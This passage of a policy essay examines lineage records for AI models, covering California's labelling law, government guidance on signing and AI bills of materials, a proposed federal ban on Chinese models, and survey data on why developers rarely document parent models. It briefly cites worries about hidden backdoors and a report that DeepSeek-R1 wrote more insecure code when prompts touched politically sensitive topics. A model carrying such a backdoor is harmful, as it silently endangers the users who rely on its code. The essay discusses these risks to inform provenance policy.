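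If such a developer licenses the system, the contract must require the licensee to keep the system's ability to add the label. A developer who learns that a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, delayed these rules from 1 January to 2 August 2026.

In an ordinary flow-down clause, such as the one in A's licence, the developer chooses the restriction and can waive it, but here the state sets the term and requires the developer to impose it. If A generated images and had enough users for the law to apply, B's developer would have to keep the labels working, and A's developer could not waive that requirement.

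The Act doesn't expressly require B's developer to impose the same term on D's developer, so A's developer would have to add that requirement to its licence. The duty to revoke a licence within 96 hours is also hard to reconcile with permissive licences such as Apache 2.0, which grants irrevocable rights. That duty depends on what the developer knows. Lineage records would help A's developer find descendants that had lost their labels, but it has a reason not to look for them, because each discovery could oblige it to act.

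AB 853 also covers websites that offer the weights or source code of generative AI systems for download, which would include Hugging Face. From 1 January 2027, they must not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required labels. This amounts to a narrow admission check, and the word "knowingly" limits it because a site that never tests its models will know about few failures. Even a site that tests them might miss some, because the software around the weights often adds the label, and users can replace that software.

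### Official guidance on signing and bills of materials

Government agencies have recommended much of what a lineage record needs, mainly to protect models from tampering. In 2023, the British and American cybersecurity agencies, with partners including Germany and France, advised developers to share hashes or signatures of model files as soon as training ends. ETSI, a European standards body, likewise tells developers to publish hashes of the model components they share, but neither recommendation would link a derivative to the original model.

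The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest to asking for lineage records. Its 2024 guidance on developing generative AI securely recommends tracking where a model, its components and its derivatives come from. It also advises developers to check an existing model's origin and integrity before using it, and to sign changes to models. Developers of B and D who followed this advice would have most of the facts for a lineage record, though not necessarily A's licence terms.

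In their 2025 guidance, which focuses on data, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners recommend signing datasets, including those used for fine-tuning, and having whoever revises a dataset sign the revision. In the same year, the G7 countries, led by Germany and Italy, published a shared vision for AI bills of materials. It treats models and datasets as components to list, so a parent model would belong in the inventory, but it sets out aims and doesn't provide a form for developers to fill in.

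Voluntary guidance can become binding through contracts. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) points out that NIST can't make its guidelines compulsory, but that its guidance on protecting sensitive government information became a condition of defence contracts. A recommendation to track a model's parents could become binding in the same way.

### Chinese models and federal contracts

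On 20 November 2026, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of an investigation they began in April. Their 12 recommendations include barring Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, setting a standard for model provenance, and creating an AI bill of materials (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). The report has no legal force, but others in Congress also support a ban. In June 2025, leaders of the China committee from both parties proposed a similar one for federal agencies (Baksh and Friedman, 2025, *House China panel proposes ban on federal agencies using artificial intelligence tech*).

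The chairmen compare Chinese models to Huawei network equipment, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. They acknowledge that models are harder to find, because someone can download one, adapt it, rename it and put it in another product without disclosing its origin. A ban on models only under their original names would be easy to avoid, so the government would have to decide which derivatives the ban covers. The table compares three possible rules.

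| Model | Bar models released by Chinese developers | Also bar models with weights that a Chinese developer trained | Also bar models trained on a Chinese model's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5, from Moonshot AI | Barred | Barred | Barred |
| Composer 2, which Cursor built on Kimi K2.5 | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
| An American merge of two Llama fine-tunes, one of them Chinese | Allowed | Barred | Barred |
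| An American model trained from scratch, partly on Qwen's answers | Allowed | Allowed | Barred |

The first rule is the easiest to apply but lets a contractor use Composer 2. The third would be very hard to enforce, because lineage tests are least reliable for distillation and a developer may not know who wrote the text in a public dataset. The second is the most workable. It also fits *Two Loops* (2026), in which the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, defines derivatives as models modified from base models. But it would bar the merge in the third row even if the Chinese fine-tune contributed very little.

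Contractors would need evidence from their suppliers, because they can't examine the weights of a model they use as an online service. The obvious evidence would be a signed bill of materials listing every parent model. Procurement law would also give the signature more force than it has elsewhere. Under the US False Claims Act, a company that knowingly lies to the government to get paid can owe three times the government's losses, whether or not anyone holds copyright in the weights. A contractor who honestly repeated a supplier's false statement would face much less legal risk, so the rule would have to require suppliers to sign too.

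### Arguments over a ban

Supporters argue that origin is a sensible criterion because the government can't rely on tests to find a well-hidden flaw or establish that a model is safe. In a letter quoted in Semafor's *Republican urges Trump administration to ban Chinese AI for contractors*, Senator Tom Cotton warned of hidden backdoors and wrote that "auditing produces limited assurances". Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies told Smalley that companies will ignore security to save money.

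Some problems also appear to remain when a model runs on American computers. Just Security cites a finding by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when prompts mentioned topics that are politically sensitive in China. As with Llama's fine-tunes, descent from R1 is a reason to test a model for the flaw, not proof that the model has it, although the chairmen assume that derivatives keep the original model's behaviour.

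Critics of a ban on Chinese models disagree about what should replace it. Just Security's article favours restrictions eventually, but only after the government has tested the models and published the results. It argues that a ban can't recall weights people have already downloaded, and that a ban without published evidence would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. The article also dismisses labels for services that use Chinese models as meaningless without public test results. That goes too far, because a buyer who knows a model's parent can at least look for tests of that parent.

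Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes safety tests for all models, whatever their origin. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* opposes a ban because it would invite retaliation and weaken the incentive to innovate.

Industry groups want to keep open-weight models available. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarises a July statement from 32 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. The signatories concede that modified versions are hard to trace but oppose prohibiting open weights. In the copy published by Microsoft (2026), they argue that relying on closed models creates "a small number of single points of failure". They also defend distillation as a common and legitimate technique, so many of them would probably object to the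 third rule in the table. Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that in December the Business Software Alliance also urged lawmakers to preserve access.

The government would still need records if it tested models instead of banning them. If it approved A, a contractor who wanted to use B would have to show either that B had passed its own tests or that it was an exact copy of A. A hash could show that B was an exact copy. If B were a fine-tune of A, the government would have to decide how much change requires a new test, and a compute threshold as high as the EU's would let B avoid one even if its safeguards had been removed.

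## Why have lineage records not been widely adopted?

Developers could already write a useful lineage record with existing formats and free software, but hardly any do. *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of how people document and trace models. The respondents were 50 producers, who had published models on Hugging Face, and 95 users, whose applications on GitHub load models from it.

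The researchers emailed invitations in April and May 2026, some at random and some to recently active developers. Only about 7% of the producers and 5% of the users replied. People with strong views on documentation may have been more likely to answer, and the sample probably includes few companies that keep their models private, so the percentages are rough estimates.

Just 27.9% of producers and 31.4% of users had managed to trace a model's lineage beyond its immediate parent. These were the obstacles they named most often:

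| Obstacle | Producers | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Information scattered across Hugging Face, GitHub and papers | 54.0% | 42.1% |
| Base model undocumented | 40.0% | 45.3% |
| Several overlapping changes that are hard to separate | 36.0% | 24.2% |
| No clear link from derived models to their parents | 36.0% | 22.1% |
| No standard format for lineage | 34.0% | 27.4% |

Ajibode and colleagues conclude that tracing is rare because of poor documentation, not lack of interest, but their own figures suggest that interest is limited too. When users chose their three main worries about reusing a model, 42.1% picked performance that falls short of the developer's claims and only 6.3% picked hidden or undocumented parents. However, 23.2% picked breaching a licence, so some users may want the information in a lineage record without thinking of it as lineage.

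Producers mostly blamed a lack of time for incomplete documentation. Among those who answered the question, 64.1% said that deadlines often or always got in the way, and 38.5% said the same of technical complexity. Far fewer cited competition (12.8%) or a proprietary base model (10.3%). Producers may have underreported secrecy because it is harder to admit than being busy, but the gap is large.

Survey respondents also identified remedies that would meet resistance. Compulsory use of SPDX's AI profile came first, chosen by 60% of producers and 34.7% of users, and no user thought it would be beneficial. Tools that generate an AI bill of materials also ranked high, chosen by 32% of producers and 20% of users. Users seem to object more to the paperwork than to the disclosure, since a simple requirement to declare a model's parents was among their favourite ideas.

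### What prominent developers report

Casper and colleagues looked for five kinds of safeguard in the documentation of 16 models. Ten were popular language or multimodal models released in 2025, each from a different organisation. The other six were image or video generators that earlier researchers had highlighted as common tools for making deepfakes.

| Safeguard mentioned | Ten language and multimodal models | Six image and video models |
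|---|---|---|
| Filtering training data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Provenance techniques | 0 | 0 |

Casper and colleagues warn that "no mention" doesn't mean a developer did nothing. Developers might not use these techniques, might use them without saying so, or might be waiting for better ones. NVIDIA's model is among the ten, even though NVIDIA signs the models in its own catalogue. The provenance techniques in the paper are also mainly watermarks, lineage tests and proofs of training, rather than signed records.

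The table therefore can't show how many developers sign their models or record what those models were derived from. But it suggests that leading developers don't consider provenance worth advertising, so hobbyists who fine-tune their models have no example to follow.

### Who pays and who benefits

If B's developer wrote a lineage record, the record would mostly benefit others, such as A's developer and the companies that download E. B's developer would also have to write and sign a new record for each new version.

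Skipping documentation creates work for developers, but only later. A machine-learning engineer at a start-up, one of ten practitioners interviewed in 2022 and 2023 for *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025), said "we usually deprioritize documentation" and described spending a lot of time explaining models to people as a result.

If time is the main obstacle, software could write the record. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a training platform that does this. A developer uploads a base model, data and settings. The platform trains the model in an isolated container, hashes the inputs and outputs, and signs a bill of materials in CycloneDX format. In tests, producing the record took about 0.4 seconds whether training lasted 13 seconds or nearly four minutes.

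That result comes from small models, and hashing takes longer for large ones. More seriously, developers can't run their own code, since they could use it to falsify the record. So far the platform supports only two kinds of task in one framework, TensorFlow, and can't yet link one model's record to another's. B's developer would need a version that handles language models, and many researchers would find even that version too restrictive.

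Software also can't fill in information that nobody has written down. Ajibode and colleagues argue that finding complete information about the parent model takes more effort than generating the record. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* describes a 2024 trial at a large software company in which automated searches of websites and services such as Hugging Face could fill in only 40% of the fields for other developers' models.

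Lineage records could reach far more developers if Hugging Face made them part of every upload. The best evidence for this comes from software signing, where *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) compared registries with different policies.

| Site | Policy on signing | Signed in 2023 | Valid signatures among those |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java packages) | Required | 97.1% | 72.9% |
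| Docker Hub (software containers) | Optional, with a dedicated tool | 1.0% | 100% |
| PyPI (Python packages) | Played down from 2018, support removed in May 2023 | 0.2% | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face (changes to models) | No position | 0.1% | 23.9% |

The sites serve different communities, so the comparison doesn't prove that the requirement caused Maven Central's high rate, but it is hard to think of another explanation for such a large gap. Even with the requirement, about a quarter of Maven Central's signatures were invalid, mostly because keys were expired, missing or faulty. Docker Hub had no invalid signatures because its tool doesn't let people upload them.

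Schorlemmer and colleagues found that well-known attacks such as SolarWinds and new government guidance had no visible effect on package signing. If model developers behave similarly, publicity about models with undeclared parents will not change much either. But developers who had signed a package once usually kept signing it, which is a good reason to make the first signature easy.

In November 2024, PyPI introduced attestations, which link a package to the source code and the automated process that produced it. According to Sigstore, projects that use trusted publishing and the standard GitHub workflow create them by default, with no keys to manage. PyPI had found that many of its older signatures could not be verified, so it now checks each attestation at upload and rejects any that fail (PyPI, 2024). Attestations accompanied 17% of uploads in 2025 (PyPI, 2025).

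That is impressive growth for an optional feature, but most packages still have no attestation. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) found that the share of packages with an attestation on their latest release ranged from only 2.0% to 6.6% across four registries. Active projects upload often, so when they adopt attestations, the share of uploads with attestations rises faster than the share of packages.

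Hugging Face already has trusted publishing and could add attestations by default. But many people upload models straight from the machine that trained them, so training and upload software would need to do the same.

### Duties that silence avoids

Naming a parent model can hurt a developer's business. If D's developer lists C, customers learn that they are not allowed to use D commercially. A company that names a Chinese parent could lose federal contracts if Congress adopts the proposed ban. A developer who leaves the field blank avoids these problems unless someone discovers the parent.

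It is unclear how many developers stay silent for this reason. The survey's closest figure is the 17.9% of producers who often or always left documentation incomplete because they were unsure what was safe or appropriate to disclose.

The badges that Chae and colleagues propose could partly offset the disadvantages of disclosure. None of the producers in the survey expected badges to be hard to adopt, but that doesn't show that badges would persuade anyone to name a parent model they would rather not disclose. Users might notice the badges, since 37.5% rated documentation as critical when choosing a model, compared with 8.3% for "likes" and other signs of popularity.

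A hub should award a badge for a complete, signed record, whatever terms the record contains. If it reserved badges for models without inherited restrictions, developers would have another reason to hide those restrictions.

A badge's success would also be hard to judge. Solarin and colleagues found that outsiders could rebuild packages from source code more often when the packages had attestations, but mainly because the projects that adopted attestations already had better habits. Models with badges might likewise have better documentation even if the badges had improved nothing.

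A large customer can press suppliers to provide lineage records by refusing to buy models without them, but experience with software bills of materials is discouraging. Suppliers in the United States increasingly have to provide these documents, along with attestations and records of origin. Yet *Establishing a Baseline of Software Supply Chain Security Task Adoption* (2025) found that all three were among the security tasks organisations were least likely to have adopted. Its interviews suggested that some people still see them as a formality, and that the organisations receiving them don't yet use them.

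*SBOMs into Agentic AIBOMs* (2026) similarly reports that software developers find the documents useful but their customers don't know what to do with them. *Beyond Compliance* (2026) also reviews earlier studies that found limited use in practice.

Maven Central's requirement probably worked better because developers could not publish without a signature. A purchasing rule would need something similar, such as an automatic admission check, because suppliers would soon notice if buyers filed the records without reading them.

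### Competing formats

B's developer would have to choose between SPDX, CycloneDX and several newer formats. *Policy-driven Software Bill of Materials on GitHub* (2025) mentions poor compatibility between formats as one reason people question the value of software bills of materials.

A shared format would not be enough, because the tools that fill it in can be unreliable. *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap* (2026) found that tools examining the same software sometimes agreed on only 8% to 13% of the packages it contained, and that they identified those packages' licences correctly less than 20% of the time. Models may be even harder to examine, since they come without lists of dependencies.

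SPDX's AI profile can hold 13 of the 14 types of information that its designers took from the EU AI Act's rules on registering and testing high-risk systems, so a lack of fields is not the main obstacle to adoption. Such broad coverage may be part of what puts people off. One producer in the survey compared tracking every data source to trying "to count every grain of sand on a beach".

A more promising approach is to agree on a few fields, such as the parents, their hashes, the type of change and the inherited terms, and let software convert them into either format. PyPI's attestations are modest evidence for this approach, because they spread quickly while recording much less than a full bill of materials. Hugging Face could begin with the `base_model` and `license` fields that uploaders already know.

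### Trade secrets and anonymous developers

The survey probably understates how common secrecy is, because the companies with the most to hide don't publish their models on Hugging Face. A company that sells access to a modified open-weight model may regard the parent's name as its most valuable secret, because a competitor who knew it could build a similar product. One user in the survey declined to explain in detail how their company deals with flawed models: "Not willing to reveal trade secrets, sorry."

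Such a company could answer honestly with a private record for auditors, or a public one that marks the parent as undisclosed, but it may not bother unless customers ask. Vandendriessche and colleagues' platform allows private records by letting the developer decide whether to publish the bill of materials.

Signing can also expose individuals. When someone signs through Sigstore with a personal account, the account's email address goes into a public log that nobody can edit. This could deter volunteers who work under a pseudonym, or researchers who must stay anonymous during peer review.

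People who publish models could sign in a project's name instead of their own. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) shows that when an automated system signs a package, the certificate names the code repository, the workflow file and the branch or version tag, and doesn't need to name a person. Software that checks this identity has to allow for some changes in it. When Santos-Grueiro simulated a rule that raised an alert after any change, 75.8% of packages with at least two such signatures triggered one, largely because the branch or tag had changed.

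A hub could also sign on behalf of an account, as Kaggle has tried. A pseudonym can show that two models come from the same developer, but it doesn't identify anyone A's developer could sue.

### Millions of models without records

Even if every new model came with a record, most existing models would still lack one. Ajibode and colleagues counted 505,277 active language models on Hugging Face at the end of 2025, from 90,351 contributors. They found public email addresses for only 5,981 of those contributors, or less than 7%, so it would be difficult to ask most of the others for a record.

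Software can draft records for old models. Vandendriessche and colleagues describe ALOHA, a tool that builds an AI bill of materials from a model's Hugging Face page. ALOHA can't find a parent model that the uploader left out, so a hub would have to label these drafts as unsigned and unverified. A developer who is still active could correct the draft and sign it.

It makes sense to create records first for models with many descendants, and later for abandoned experiments that nobody downloads. In IBM's granite-3.1 family, records for just two fine-tunes would link 128 other models to the original.

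### Would compulsory records harm open research?

The main objection to making records compulsory is that large companies have staff to write them, while a student who publishes a fine-tune does not. If the rules were complicated enough, the student might not publish at all. Chae and colleagues discuss a broader argument, based on research into nutrition labels and privacy notices, that compulsory disclosure often fails to inform anyone, costs a lot to produce, crowds out more useful information and can protect big companies from competition.

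Supporters of lineage records reply that consumer labels are for ordinary consumers, whereas people who build on models have the technical knowledge to use what they read. But many organisations receive software bills of materials and do nothing with them, which weakens this reply. The reply also doesn't help a student whose problem is the work of writing the record.

Chae and colleagues' other replies are stronger. They distinguish between disclosing facts about a model, which need not take long, and restricting what people may do with it. They also argue that clear rules could help researchers who are unsure what a licence allows. They want requirements to increase with a model's capabilities and risks, and they warn that governments may impose harsher rules if voluntary measures fail.

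Maven Central has required signatures since 2005 and still had almost 500,000 packages in early 2024, so a platform can impose a requirement and still attract many packages. However, nobody knows how many developers the requirement deterred, and signing a file is easier than documenting a model.

A strict rule can also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. In November 2025, the JavaScript package installer pnpm added an optional setting that refuses a release with weaker evidence of origin than an earlier one. Santos-Grueiro tested it on the latest versions of 1,000 popular packages and 997 less popular, recently updated ones. The setting blocked 1.6% of the popular packages and 7.6% of the others. Most of the failures came from fixes to older versions, which maintainers had often published by hand, and a single security fix caused 14 of the 16 failures among popular packages.

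The setting could have caught few attacks, because only 17.5% of the packages that attackers targeted had any earlier evidence to compare. A hub that refused models with incomplete records might also catch few attacks while burdening mainly small, honest developers.

Exempting small developers would defeat the purpose, because a lineage often passes through one of them. If B's developer were exempt, D's and E's users would still have no link to A. Asking small developers for very little would be better. B's developer could select A from a list, and the hub could add the hashes and copy A's terms. Only companies that release powerful models should have to provide more.
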